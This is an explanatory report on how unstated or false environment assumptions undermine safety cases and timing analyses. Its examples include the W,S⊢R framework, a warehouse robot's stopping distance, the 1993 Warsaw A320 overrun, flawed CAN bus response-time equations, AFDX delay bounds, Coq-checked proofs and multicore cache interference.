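# Environment assumptions left out of safety cases and timing analyses, and how audits find them

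## How a correct analysis can give a wrong answer about a real system

An environment assumption is a statement about a system's surroundings that must be true for an analysis of the system to hold. The environment is everything the analysis depends on outside the part the engineers have modelled, including the hardware, the other software running on it, the people who operate the machine or walk in front of it, the weather, the roads, and the organisations in charge of maintenance. Nobody can model all of that, so every calculation or argument about safety rests on environment assumptions. Some turn out to be false and others were never written down, so an analysis can contain no mistakes and still give the wrong answer about the real machine.

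Engineers and outside reviewers have looked for such gaps in car networks, aircraft, driverless taxis, proofs about neural networks and AI companies' safety documents. They mostly examined safety cases and timing analyses.

### Safety cases and timing analyses

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. Regulators, customers or the developer's own managers read it before deciding whether to put the system into service. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, prefers the wider term "assurance case", which also covers properties other than safety. His *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015) divides such a case into a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim states the property the developers want to establish, for example that a delivery robot will not injure anyone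 in a particular warehouse. The evidence consists of facts about the design, the development and the tests. The argument connects the two in small steps, each of which supports one claim by pointing to evidence or to narrower claims. Rushby calls most of these steps inductive, meaning that they strongly support a conclusion without guaranteeing it.

A safety case also needs a stated context (what the system is and where it will work) and a list of what its authors take for granted. Assumptions get into an argument very easily. Rushby imagines engineers who argue that some part of an aircraft is safe because it is safe in the air, on the ground and in the transition between them. The conclusion follows only if the aircraft has no other mode of operation, and the engineers have to write down that assumption and defend it.

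A timing analysis checks whether a piece of software will always finish soon enough. The software's worst-case execution time is the longest it can take when it runs without interruption. Usually other programs need the same processor, memory or network, and engineers call the resulting delay interference. The worst-case response time includes these delays and covers everything from the event that triggers a task to the task's completion. Analysts use response-time equations to add up the delays for a known set of tasks, then compare the total with the deadline. The result often serves as evidence in a safety case, so a timing mistake can undermine a safety claim several steps higher in the argument.

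### What a specification needs from the world

Michael Jackson, a British software consultant, and Pamela Zave, then a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, gave the clearest account of how the environment enters such reasoning. They developed it in the 1990s because, as Zave recalls, they felt they could not write meaningful specifications until they better understood some basic matters, including what it means to refine a requirement.

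They begin by separating the machine, which is the computer together with the software that somebody has to write, from the environment in which it will work. A requirement, R, is a condition that people want to be true in the environment. A specification, S, describes what the machine must do at its boundary with the environment, in terms of the signals that pass between them. Between S and R lies a set of facts about the environment that hold whatever the machine does. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes E for these facts. With W, for "world", in place of his E, the relation that must hold is:

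W, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means "entails": from W and S together, one can deduce R.

Jackson's example is a lift. A sensor at each floor switches on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below floor level, and a car whose motor has just switched off rises another 8 inches before it halts. Those two facts belong to W. S requires the software to run the motor until the sensor switches on and then cut the motor. The car therefore stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough to satisfy R. If a worn brake lets the car coast for 12 inches instead, it stops almost four inches too high, but a programmer who checks the software against S will find nothing wrong with it.

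Jackson insists that R must be deducible from W and S with no further knowledge of the environment. A weaker statement is that R happens to be true whenever W and S are. That might be correct for every lift anyone has ever inspected and still depend on some fact missing from W. In that case, Jackson points out, the statement is itself another assertion about the environment. An omitted assumption is further knowledge that the deduction turns out to need.

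What counts as the environment depends on what is being built. Jackson notes that for the developers of an operating system's kernel, it includes the rest of the same computer and the programs running on it. W can therefore include facts about timing as well as facts about floors and brakes. In *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, Jackson and Zave (1995) specify the control software for a turnstile at a zoo and assume that each electrical signal arrives the instant it is sent. They say openly that this ignores the transmission delay and judge it reasonable for a turnstile, so a reader can see the assumption and challenge it. They explain that if the delay ever matters, the cable can be treated as another part of the environment, with separate events at its two ends.

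### A robot that should stop in time

An invented example shows what happens when nobody takes that trouble. A warehouse robot drives at 2 m/s. Its sensor detects obstacles 2 m ahead, its software needs 0.2 s of computing to send the brake command, and its brakes slow it at 2 m/s². The requirement is that it never runs into an obstacle that is standing still. If v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration, the stopping distance is

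d = v·t + v²/(2a)

which comes to 0.4 m before the brakes act and 1 m afterwards, or 1.4 m in all. The robot has 0.6 m to spare, and the analyst approves it.

| Situation | Deceleration | Reaction time | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| As analysed | 2 m/s² | 0.2 s | 1.4 m |
| Wet floor | 1 m/s² | 0.2 s | 2.4 m |
| Busy processor | 2 m/s² | 0.6 s | 2.2 m |
| Wet floor and busy processor | 1 m/s² | 0.6 s | 3.2 m |
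| Damp floor and fairly busy processor | 1.5 m/s² | 0.4 s | 2.1 m |

On a wet floor the robot needs 2.4 m to stop and hits the obstacle. The analyst took the braking figure from a test on a dry floor and treated it as a property of the brakes alone, but it also depends on the floor. The analysis left out a physical assumption, that the floor is dry.

The busy processor is a matter of timing. The software still does its 0.2 s of computing, exactly as specified, but a program that updates the robot's map gets the processor first and holds it for 0.4 s. The analyst used a worst-case execution time where the calculation called for a worst-case response time, and so relied without noticing on the assumption that nothing else would be running. The robot now needs 2.2 m. (As it happens, it strikes the obstacle at the same speed in both cases, about 0.9 m/s.)

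The last row of the table is the hardest to catch because it combines two conditions that are each harmless alone. The robot stops in about 1.7 m on a damp floor that limits braking to 1.5 m/s², and in 1.8 m with a reaction time of 0.4 s. Together, the two conditions use up the whole margin, so an auditor who varies one condition at a time would pass this robot.

Engineers call a result like the 1.4 m optimistic because it is more favourable than the truth. A pessimistic analysis errs on the safe side. Always assuming a wet floor and a busy processor would give 3.2 m, and the robot would have to stay a little under 1.5 m/s to stop within 2 m. It would then run a quarter slower even on days when the floor is dry, which is why engineers don't assume the worst about everything. An analysis is sound if it never classifies an unsafe system as safe, however pessimistic it is. But soundness is relative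 to a model. The stopping-distance formula is sound for a robot on a dry floor with a processor to itself, but not for the robot in the warehouse.

### The Warsaw overrun of 1993

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt ran off the end of a wet runway at Warsaw and hit an embankment. One pilot and one passenger died. According to the official accident report, as transcribed by the University of Bielefeld (1996), the ground spoilers, panels on the wings that destroy lift after landing, would extend only if the shock-absorbing struts of both main landing gears had compressed under a load of at least 6,300 kg each, or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. The thrust reversers depended on the struts alone, and the wheel brakes had a separate condition based on wheel speed. The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so they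 had added 20 knots to their approach speed. An aircraft that lands fast keeps more lift and sits lightly on the runway, according to the commentary in *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*. The crew also landed with the aircraft banked against a crosswind. The right gear touched down 770 m past the start of the runway, and the left gear followed nine seconds later, at 1,525 m. Until then the spoilers and reversers stayed locked, and the crew could not override the lock. The wheel brakes started working about four seconds after that. Only 1,275 m of runway remained when the left gear touched down, and the aircraft was still doing 72 knots when it reached the end.

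The braking logic used strut and wheel signals as a sign that the aircraft was on the runway, which relied on two assumptions. The first is that if both struts have compressed, the aircraft is on the ground. Keeping the reversers shut in flight depends on this, and nothing at Warsaw contradicted it. The second is that if the aircraft is on the ground, the struts will compress promptly. Stopping depends on this, and it was false for nine seconds. *Performing a More Realistic and Complete Safety Analysis* (Ulfat-Bunyadi, Hatebur and Heisel, 2017) uses the accident as its example of a system that behaved as specified while an assumption about its environment failed. The paper's summary of the accident, in which an autopilot blocks reverse thrust because the wheels aren't turning, oversimplifies the logic, but its diagnosis fits the accident report.

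The investigators, however, named the crew's decisions as the cause. The tailwind was well over the 10-knot limit, the touchdown came late, and the crew could still have abandoned the landing. The investigators listed the design of the braking logic and the operations manual's thin guidance on landing distances among the factors that also affected what the crew did. When the assumption failed, the crew lost braking they were counting on, in a landing that was already going badly.

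Jackson describes a similar substitution at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a panel light contributed to the 1979 accident. The light showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that worked a valve. Operators read it as showing that the valve was shut, but the valve was open.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, the step in which engineers check that a system meets its stated safety requirements. They trace all failures of modern aircraft to an earlier step, in which engineers have to establish that the safety requirements deal with every hazard. This doesn't show how many of the failures came from bad environment assumptions, because failures at that step can also come from a hazard that nobody thought of or a requirement that somebody got wrong.

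### Three kinds of failure

When an analysis gives a wrong answer about a real system, it helps to ask what would have been needed to get the right one.

A *reasoning error* is a mistake in the argument or proof that would remain even if every assumption were true. Suppose the warehouse manager wants the robot to drive at 2.5 m/s. The analyst increases the stopping distance in proportion to the speed, from 1.4 m to 1.75 m, and approves the change. But braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so the true stopping distance is 2.06 m. The robot will hit the obstacle even if the floor is dry and the processor is idle.

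A *false stated assumption* is a written environment assumption that does not hold in use. For example, a safety case contains the assumption "the floor is dry", but cleaners mop every night during the robot's shift. The assumption may well have been true when it was written. Jackson warns that W has to describe the environment as it will be once the machine is operating there, and that installing a machine tends to change traffic patterns and people's habits in ways that are hard to predict.

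An *omitted assumption* is one that the analysis needs and nowhere states. Nobody mentions the floor.

Rushby's later lectures, *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (2017), list four claims that anyone who vouches for a system must be able to justify: that the requirements capture what the customer wants, that the assumptions correctly describe the world, that the specification satisfies the requirements given those assumptions, and that the implementation satisfies the specification given the same assumptions. A false stated assumption makes the second claim untrue, and a reasoning error undermines the justification for the third or fourth. An omitted assumption is harder to classify, because every listed assumption can be true and the specification can seem to satisfy the requirements when the person checking unknowingly supplies the missing fact from common sense. The deduction is strictly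 incomplete, but unlike a reasoning error, it can be repaired by adding the missing fact as an assumption.

The boundaries between these cases are not perfectly sharp. Any invalid argument becomes valid if you add the premise that its conclusion follows, so the missing statement has to be something a person could go and check, such as how well a floor grips. An analyst who writes "the brakes slow the robot at 2 m/s²" has arguably made a statement that is false on a wet floor. It seems more useful to call the assumption about the floor omitted, since the sentence gives a reviewer no reason to check the floor. Warsaw is hard to classify because the investigators' findings do not establish whether Airbus's engineers had ever written down that a landed aircraft compresses both struts promptly.

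The omitted assumption is the hardest of the three to find. A reviewer can catch a reasoning error by redoing the reasoning, and can test a stated assumption by comparing it with the world. Both methods check only what is written down, so neither will reveal an omitted assumption, however careful the reviewer is. Asking the people who wrote the analysis may not help much either, because, as Ulfat-Bunyadi and her co-authors observe, developers do not always document their assumptions and are often unaware of making them.

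Charitable readers make the problem worse. Jackson argues that when the terms in a description are vague, readers tend to reinterpret a sentence that looks false until it comes out true. A reviewer checking the robot's braking figure, for example, might think "on a dry floor, obviously" and move on without noting that the analysis never states this assumption.

Developers can't solve the problem by writing down every assumption, either. Jackson holds that any general statement about the physical world may have an unlimited number of exceptions. Rushby makes a similar point about assurance, which has to cover a potentially infinite range of circumstances with finite resources. The problem is worse than usual for developers of general-purpose AI models. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that the environment where such a model will be used is typically unknown, so its developer can hardly begin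 to write W.

A reviewer can look for defeaters, which are specific reasons for doubting a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of a safety case. "The robot might not be safe" is too vague to count, but "the cleaners mop aisle four at noon, and the brake tests took place on a dry floor" is a defeater, and engineers can use it to decide what to measure next. There are several methods of searching for defeaters, with mixed results. Rushby sets a severe standard for the search, requiring engineers to have considered everything that can go wrong so thoroughly that no new information could change their assessment. The robot's safety case fell short of this standard, because the cleaning rota would have changed the engineers' assessment.

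## The CAN bus in cars: a timing guarantee that stood for over a decade

The Controller Area Network (CAN) is a cable that the computers in a car use to send each other short messages. Robert Bosch GmbH began developing it in 1983, and Mercedes first built it into a production car, the S-class, in 1991. CAN replaced hundreds of separate wires. For example, when a driver presses the brake pedal, one computer reads the switch and sends a message. A computer at the back of the car receives the message and turns on the brake lights within a few tens of milliseconds of the pedal press.

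A message with a deadline on a car's CAN bus has to arrive on time however busy the bus is. In 1994 Ken Tindell, Alan Burns and their colleagues published a way to calculate the longest delay any message could face. Carmakers adopted it, toolmakers built it into commercial software, and over 200 papers cited it. Twelve years later Burns and three other researchers showed that the calculation could approve a network on which a message misses its deadline. They corrected this reasoning error, but the new calculation still depends on assumptions about the chips that connect each computer to the bus, and some cars do not satisfy them.

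### How messages compete for the cable

Only one message can travel on a CAN bus at a time. Each message has a unique number, its identifier, which also sets its priority, and lower numbers are more urgent. Each computer sends its messages through a chip called a controller, which waits until the bus is idle. All controllers with something to send then start at once and transmit their identifiers bit by bit. On the bus, a 0 overrides a 1, so a controller that sends a 1 but reads back a 0 is competing with a more urgent message and stops sending.

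Suppose three controllers start with the identifiers 11001000110, 11011000111 and 11001000101. All three first send 110. On the fourth bit, the second controller sends a 1 while the others send a 0, so it drops out. The remaining two agree until the tenth bit, where the first sends a 1 and the third sends a 0. The first then drops out, and the third sends the rest of its message.

Once a message has won access to the bus, no other message can interrupt it. An urgent message that becomes ready after that has to wait until the bus is free, even if the message being sent only reports the position of a window switch. The wait is short because a message carries at most eight bytes of data. With an 11-bit identifier, the whole message is at most 135 bits long, which takes 1.08 ms to send on a slow bus that carries 125,000 bits per second.

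### The equation of 1994

Researchers already had equations for processors on which an urgent task interrupts a less urgent one. Tindell and his colleagues treated the bus as a processor and the messages as its tasks, and adjusted the equations because a message cannot be interrupted. Their worst-case response time for a message is

R = J + w + C

J is the longest time between the event that triggers the message, such as the closing of the brake switch, and the moment the message is ready to send. C is the longest time it takes to send. The difficult part is w, the longest wait for the bus:

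w = B + Σ ⌈(w + Jₖ + τ) / Tₖ⌉ · Cₖ

B is the blocking time, which equals the time needed to send the longest less urgent message, because one such message may have just started. The sum covers every more urgent message k. Tₖ is the shortest time between two events that trigger k, and the half-brackets mean "round up", so the rounded fraction is the number of times k can delay the message during the wait. Each delay adds Cₖ. Jₖ accounts for a late instance of k being followed closely by an on-time one, and τ, the length of one bit, allows for a message that becomes ready at the last moment.

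The unknown w appears on both sides because a longer wait gives other messages more chances to be sent first. An engineer starts with w = B, calculates the right-hand side, substitutes the result for w and repeats until w stops growing or the message is certain to be late.

Davis, Burns and colleagues (2007) report in *Controller Area Network (CAN) schedulability analysis* that before this calculation was available, engineers typically loaded their buses to no more than 30 or 40% of capacity and relied on extensive testing. With it, they could load them to about 80%. Volvo used the calculation for the S80 from 1995, and it became the basis of a commercial tool, Volcano Network Architect.

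### Three messages that break the guarantee

Davis and colleagues refute the old analysis with a network of three messages on a 125 kbit/s bus. Each carries seven bytes of data, takes 1 ms to send and is ready as soon as its triggering event occurs, so J is zero.

| Message | Priority | Period | Deadline | Response time, 1994 analysis | True worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | highest | 2.5 ms | 2.5 ms | 2 ms | 2 ms |
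| B | middle | 3.5 ms | 3.25 ms | 3 ms | 3 ms |
| C | lowest | 3.5 ms | 3.25 ms | 3 ms | 3.5 ms |

In the old calculation for message C, the blocking term B is zero because no message is less urgent. Messages A and B each go once while C waits, so w = 2 ms. Putting 2 ms back into the equation gives 2 ms again, because neither message is due a second time by then. Adding 1 ms to send C gives 3 ms, which is 0.25 ms less than the deadline.

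If all three messages become ready at time zero, the bus does this:

| Time | On the bus | Messages that become ready |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 ms | A | A, B and C at 0 ms |
| 1–2 ms | B | |
| 2–3 ms | C | A at 2.5 ms |
| 3–4 ms | A | B and C at 3.5 ms |
| 4–5 ms | B | |
| 5–6 ms | A | A at 5 ms |
| 6–7 ms | C | |

The first C finishes after 3 ms, as calculated. While it is on the bus, A becomes ready again and has to wait half a millisecond. This delays A's transmission into the time when the second C is waiting. The second C becomes ready at 3.5 ms and finishes 3.5 ms later, at 7 ms, missing its deadline at 6.75 ms.

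The fault is even clearer if B and C each have a period of 3.25 ms instead of 3.5 ms. The old equation gives the same response times as before, so the network still passes, but the three messages now need 102% of the bus's capacity, according to Davis's lecture slides, *Controller Area Network (CAN) Schedulability Analysis*. Any user of the equation could have tried an overloaded bus and seen that something was wrong, without knowing where the mistake was.

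### Why the first instance is not always the worst

The old equation calculates the delay of only the first instance of a message after all messages become ready at once. That is enough on a processor where urgent tasks interrupt less urgent ones, provided that no task's deadline is longer than its period. When a task finishes there, no more urgent task can be waiting, so no backlog carries over to the next instance. On a CAN bus, a more urgent message can be waiting when a less urgent one finishes, as A was at 3 ms, and this backlog can delay the less urgent message's next instance.

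Davis and colleagues describe the flaw as an implicit assumption that the backlog always clears in time. This report still classes it as a reasoning error, because the assumption can be checked without examining a car. It is false even for the bus that the equations describe, which has perfect controllers and no electrical noise.

Early in 2006 Reinder Bril, at the Technical University of Eindhoven, refuted an analysis that Burns had published in 1994 for tasks that others can interrupt only at certain points. This led to the discovery that the CAN equations, which built on Burns's work, had essentially the same flaw. In May 2006 *Message response time analysis for ideal controller area network (CAN) refuted*, by Bril, Lukkien and colleagues, gave two counterexamples. In one, which uses realistic CAN message lengths, the old analysis gives a worst-case response time of 285 bit times for the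 lowest-priority message, but the true figure is 341. In the other, which uses abstract time units, the third instance of the message is the slowest, so checking one extra instance would not have been enough either.

A reader can check a counterexample by drawing the timeline and counting. Finding one requires some idea of where to look, though, and both of the examples from May 2006 needed a bus loaded to about 98%. A failed search also doesn't show that an analysis is sound.

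The correct method had been available for most of those years. Research on processors from 1990 and 1991 had shown that analysts sometimes have to examine several instances of a task. In 1996, George, Rivierre and Spuri published an analysis for tasks that cannot be interrupted, which examines every relevant instance. But Davis and colleagues point out that a proof about priorities in the same report relies on the false assumption that the first instance is always the slowest.

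### The correction, and a simpler safe test

The revised analysis first works out how long the backlog can last. A busy period for message m is a stretch of time in which the bus never catches up with the messages that are at least as urgent as m. Its greatest length, t, comes from an equation much like the old one, except that the sum now includes m itself:

t = B + Σ ⌈(t + Jₖ) / Tₖ⌉ · Cₖ

For message C the successive values are 1, 3, 4, 6 and 7 ms, where they settle. C becomes ready every 3.5 ms, so two instances fall within the busy period and the engineer has to check both. Numbering them from q = 0, the wait of each, measured from the start of the busy period, is

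w(q) = B + q·C + Σ ⌈(w(q) + Jₖ + τ) / Tₖ⌉ · Cₖ

where the sum again covers only the more urgent messages. The response time is J + w(q) − q·T + C, since instance q becomes ready q periods after the first. The second C has a wait of 6 ms by this measure, and 6 − 3.5 + 1 = 3.5 ms.

Davis and colleagues also offer a quick repair for existing software. It keeps the 1994 equation but replaces the blocking time B with the larger of B and the message's own transmission time C. This treats the previous instance of a message as another possible source of blocking. A cruder version always uses the transmission time of the longest message that CAN permits. Both tests are pessimistic but sound, as long as no message's deadline exceeds its period. For the three-message network, the first test reaches 4 ms for message C on its first pass and rejects it.

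The review also found smaller mistakes. Transmitters insert an extra bit after every five identical bits in a row, and the old formula for message length did not account for inserted bits triggering further insertions. The original papers claimed that a simple deadline-based rule for choosing priorities would always find a workable order if one existed. Davis and colleagues give an example of three messages where the rule's order leads to a missed deadline, but all three meet their deadlines when the last two are swapped.

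### Which cars were at risk

The old analysis is always correct for the two most urgent messages. It is also correct for any other message if at least one less urgent message is as long or longer, because the blocking time B already covers the delay that the equation missed. If all messages are the same length, only the least urgent one can have a false guarantee.

A lightly loaded bus can still be unsafe. Davis and colleagues construct a ten-message network on which the old analysis fails at 9.2% of capacity, and a hundred-message network on which it fails at 0.82%. They call these networks pathological because most of the messages are extremely rare and can be extremely late. But cars have messages with large queuing jitter (J), typically ones that a computer forwards from another network, so they advise engineers not to rely on a low load for safety.

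They nevertheless considered missed deadlines in real cars extremely unlikely. Many networks use only eight-byte messages, and in those networks the mistake can affect only one message. Many engineers had also included in their calculations a long diagnostic message that the car sends only when a mechanic has connected service equipment. The car doesn't send it in normal driving, which frees enough time to make up for the mistake. A missed deadline would also require the worst possible timing, with several messages near their maximum length. Designers also build these systems to survive some late messages. Davis asks his audience, "Will your car still work?" and gives much the same reasons for thinking it will.

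These reasons are persuasive, but they rest on common practice, not on a count of late messages in cars. One of these reasons is that engineers usually allow for at least one transmission error. Davis and colleagues prove that this allowance is large enough to absorb the flaw when no error occurs. But the allowance was meant for errors, so a network that passed the old test might meet every deadline when there are none and still lack the error tolerance its designers thought it had.

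Volcano Network Architect did not have the flaw. By 2004 carmakers had used its technology in over 20 million cars, with an average of 20 computers each. Its engineers saw the 2007 paper before publication, checked their equations and found that the tool always assumed the longest possible blocking time, whatever the priority of the message. This is equivalent to the cruder of the two safe tests. Designers work this way so that they can add test messages later without redoing the analysis. On the three-message network, this rule gives message C a response time of at least 4.08 ms, so the message fails the test, whereas the more precise blocking term would have produced a false guarantee.

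### What the corrected analysis takes for granted about controllers

The 2007 equations are correct for an ideal bus, where every controller always offers its most urgent message when the competition starts. Davis and colleagues state this assumption and warn engineers to check it. They mention a Philips controller that cannot in general do this, and an Intel one that offers messages in the order of its memory slots, so the programmer has to arrange them by urgency.

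Suppose every message on a bus takes 1 ms to send. The corrected analysis gives the highest-priority message a worst case of 2 ms, with 1 ms of blocking and 1 ms to send. But if its controller has a first-in-first-out queue, a low-priority message may already be waiting ahead of it. If four medium-priority messages are ready in other computers, they are sent first, followed by the low-priority message and then the highest-priority one. The highest-priority message finishes after about 6 ms, three times its calculated worst case.

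A controller without such a queue can cause the same trouble if it has too few transmit buffers, the memory slots from which it sends. Once unimportant messages fill them, an urgent one has to wait unless the software can withdraw a message to make room. Mubeen, Mäki-Turja and Sjödin (2014) survey these problems in *Integrating Mixed Transmission and Practical Limitations with the Worst-Case Response-Time Analysis*. Some device drivers cannot withdraw a message, and AUTOSAR, a widely used standard for car software, forbids it in some configurations. Where the software can withdraw a message, copying the urgent one into its place takes time that the 2007 equations do not include.

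Software can also break the equations' assumption that there is a minimum time between instances of a message. In HCAN, a protocol that runs on top of CAN, some messages go out both at regular intervals and whenever a value changes. Mubeen and colleagues explain that neither timer limits the combined rate. Their own analysis treats such a message as two separate ones.

It would be unfair to say the 2007 paper omits these assumptions, since it clearly states the one about controllers, but later documents can omit them. For example, an engineer enters a message list into a tool and gets back a table of response times. A timing report that reproduces this table without mentioning the controllers omits the assumption about them. If the report does state the assumption but one supplier fits a first-in-first-out controller, the stated assumption is false.

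The 1994 reasoning error was easier to correct than the problem of unsuitable controllers. Bril and his co-authors found the error without needing a car, and one revised set of equations corrected it for everyone. Finding an unsuitable controller requires reading its manual and its driver's source code, and the result for one car is weak evidence about the next. The result may not even apply throughout a single car, because different suppliers build the computers on the same bus. Researchers have extended the equations to cover first-in-first-out queues, small buffers and copying delays, but an engineer has to know what hardware is in the car to choose the right extension.

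### Electrical noise

Spark plugs, motors, radio transmitters and faulty wiring can corrupt a message on the cable. CAN controllers detect the damage and resend the message automatically, which protects the data but delays other waiting messages. The basic equations leave out these errors. Tindell and his colleagues had already shown how to add an allowance for them, and Davis and colleagues calculated that each error can add as many as 31 bits plus a repeat of the message. On the three-message network, a single error can raise the response time of A, the most urgent message, from 2 ms to about 3.25 ms, which exceeds its 2.5 ms deadline.

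In *Using Schedule-Abstraction Graphs for the Analysis of CAN Message Response Times*, Nasri, Gujarati and Brandenburg instead use a program that works through every order in which a finite set of messages can be sent on the bus. It merges branches that lead to the same situation to keep their number manageable. To represent noise, they add a chosen number of imaginary top-priority messages that can appear at any moment. In one of their small examples, a message with a deadline of 14 time units finishes by 10 with no errors but may take until 15 with two. Because the program doesn't rely on knowing in advance which instance of a message is slowest, this kind of search is also a good independent check on equations like those of 1994.

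Someone still has to decide how many errors to allow for. Nasri and colleagues suggest basing the number on interference measured where the system will operate. The calculation is then valid up to that number of errors, but it still depends on the assumption that the environment won't cause more.

### An optimistic bound for aircraft networks

Work on AFDX, the switched Ethernet network in aircraft such as the Airbus A380, contained a similar reasoning error. To certify an aircraft, engineers must calculate an upper limit on how long each message takes to cross the network. The established method, network calculus, adds up the worst delay at every switch, although no single message could meet them all. The trajectory method follows one message along its whole route and tends to give lower limits. In *Worst-case end-to-end delay analysis of an avionics AFDX network*, Bauer, Scharbarg and Fraboul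 applied both methods to an industrial network with more than 6,000 message paths. They found that the trajectory method's limits were about 10% lower on average, and recommended calculating both limits for each path and keeping the lower one.

That advice is safe only if both methods are sound. In 2013 Kemayo, Ridouard, Bauer and colleagues, in *Optimistic problems in the trajectory approach in FIFO context*, used a counterexample to show that the trajectory method is unsound. Li, Cros and George (2014), in *The Trajectory approach for AFDX FIFO networks revisited and corrected*, explain how a message in that example can take 180 µs when the method's limit is 160 µs. The method subtracts the time before the message is sent, and makes another deduction because messages that share a link have to arrive one after another. The two deductions can overlap, so the method can subtract the same time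 twice. In another example they find an error of 12.5%, and their corrected formula gives the exact delay. But Benammar, Ridouard and colleagues (2017), in *Forward End-To-End delay Analysis for AFDX networks*, note that neither the original method nor the correction has a formal proof. They also describe network calculus as the reference method for certifying civil aircraft, so the trajectory method's faulty limits probably played little part in certification.

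### Proofs that a computer checks

By 2016, many published timing analyses had been refuted. In *PROSA*, Cerqueira, Stutz and Brandenburg discuss a number of them, including the CAN equations, several analyses of tasks that wait for a device, and a paper from their own research group. Experts had written these papers carefully, and other experts had reviewed them. *PROSA* concludes that handwritten proofs are no longer reliable enough for problems this complex. It adds that combining two correct results can produce a wrong one if their unwritten assumptions differ slightly.

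Their remedy is Prosa, a library of definitions and proofs for Coq, a program that checks mathematical arguments. The researcher writes down the definitions, assumptions, theorem and proof steps, and Coq accepts the proof only if every step follows. The 1994 equation looked only at the first instance, and justifying that in Coq would have required a proof that the backlog always clears before the next one, which is false. Coq also requires assumptions to be stated explicitly, so a theorem that holds only when no deadline exceeds its period must include that condition as a hypothesis.

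Commercial timing tools are harder to check this way because their makers keep the source code secret and update it often. Fradet, Guo and Quinton, in *CertiCAN*, check the tool's results instead. Their program takes a response time calculated by RTaW-Pegase, a commercial CAN tool, and tests it against an analysis that they have proved correct in Coq. It starts with a fast, pessimistic calculation and uses a precise one only where the fast one cannot confirm the result. They ran it on 3,000 artificial car networks with 7 to 15 computers each. Most took less than four seconds and the slowest less than half a minute, so an engineer could reasonably check every design. The proofs took much more work and are nearly 19,000 lines long.

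Other researchers have since built tools that automatically write a checkable proof for each set of tasks, and have proved that the scheduler of a small operating system behaves as Prosa's definitions require. But researchers continue to write analyses by hand, and *From Intuition to Coq* (2022) notes that new refutations still appear regularly.

Coq can check that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions match the car. Cerqueira and colleagues say that a machine-checked proof is only as good as its specification, which people have to read and judge, so they keep Prosa's definitions simple and heavily commented. Fradet and colleagues make the same point about CertiCAN. They acknowledge that their model cannot easily represent clocks that drift apart, and they rely on the drift being negligible over one busy period. In their model, the bus also always sends the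 most urgent message that is ready, so in the example of the first-in-first-out queue, CertiCAN would certify a limit of 2 ms for a message that can take 6 ms.

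## Processors that share memory: delays missing from single-core analysis

Many processors in cars, aircraft and robots have several cores, which are separate computing units on one chip. Each core runs its own program, but the cores share most of the path to memory. Memory use by other cores can therefore slow a program down, even if nothing else runs on its own core.

The CAN equations treat C, the time a message takes to send, as fixed, and a message does have a maximum length. The matching equations for processors replace C with the worst-case execution time, which engineers often measure with one program running alone. On a chip with several cores, that time depends on what the other cores are running. Suppose the designers of the warehouse robot move its map program to a second core. The braking software no longer has to wait for the map program to finish, but its own 0.2 s of computing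 may now take longer. An analysis that keeps the old figure relies on the unstated assumption that the other cores are idle.

### The path of one memory request

When a program needs data, its core first checks a private cache, a small, fast memory that no other core uses. On a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer, each core has a 32 KB private data cache. If the data is in the private cache, the other cores have little effect on how long the request takes.

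If a core's private cache doesn't hold the data a program needs, the request goes to a larger cache that all the cores share. The request may have to queue on the way behind requests from other cores. Another program's data may also have pushed the needed data out of the shared cache. After such a cache miss, fetching the data from main memory can take hundreds of clock cycles instead of a few. The usual remedy is cache partitioning, which reserves part of the shared cache for each core. An operating system can do this by choosing where in memory to place each program, because a memory address determines which part of the cache its data can occupy.

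The shared cache may also stop accepting requests. A modern cache keeps working while it waits for missing data, and it records each outstanding miss in a small register. When these registers are all in use, the cache blocks every request, even for data it already holds, because it has to process a request before it can tell a hit from a miss. It also blocks when its writeback buffer, which holds modified data on its way to main memory, is full. Partitioning divides the storage space but leaves the registers and the buffer shared.

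A cache miss goes on to the memory controller, which queues requests from all cores and may serve later ones first to raise total throughput. The memory chips add further delay if they are busy with another core's data. On the eight-core Freescale P4080, a read takes between 40 and 600 cycles, depending on the number of running cores and competing tasks.

Engineers can try to limit the total delay with

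C_shared ≤ C_alone + N · D

where N is the largest number of requests the program sends to the shared cache and D is the longest extra delay for one request. Take an invented program that needs 1 ms alone on a 1.2 GHz core, or 1.2 million cycles, and sends 10,000 requests. If each waits an extra 300 cycles, the program needs another 3 million cycles and finishes after 3.5 ms. Engineers can find N by studying the program, but D depends on the hardware and on everything else that is running. The formula has an assumption of its own: that delaying one request by 300 cycles never delays the program by more than that. Some complex processors violate it.

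### Slowdowns that survive cache partitioning

Heechul Yun's group at the University of Kansas has measured these effects on commercial chips. In an early study, *Evaluating the Isolation Effect of Cache Partitioning on COTS Multicore Platforms*, Yun and Valsan found that programs sharing a cache without restriction could make a task take up to 103 times as long. Partitioning the cache almost completely removed cache interference on an in-order processor, which executes instructions strictly in sequence. But on out-of-order processors, which start later instructions while earlier ones wait for data, a task could still take up to 14 times as long even with partitioning.

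In *Addressing Isolation Challenges of Non-blocking Caches for Multicore Real-Time Systems*, Valsan, Yun and Farshchi traced the remaining delay to the registers that track cache misses. They first measured how many misses each core could have outstanding at once. Their test program followed several chains of memory addresses, where each address gives the location of the next, so each chain could produce only one miss at a time. They added chains until the program stopped getting faster, then repeated the test on all four cores to find the limit of the shared memory system.

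| Processor | Outstanding misses per core | Four cores together | Limit of the shared system |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARM Cortex-A7 (in-order) | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| ARM Cortex-A9 (out-of-order) | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| ARM Cortex-A15 (out-of-order) | 6 | 24 | 11 |
| Intel Nehalem (out-of-order) | 10 | 40 | 16 |

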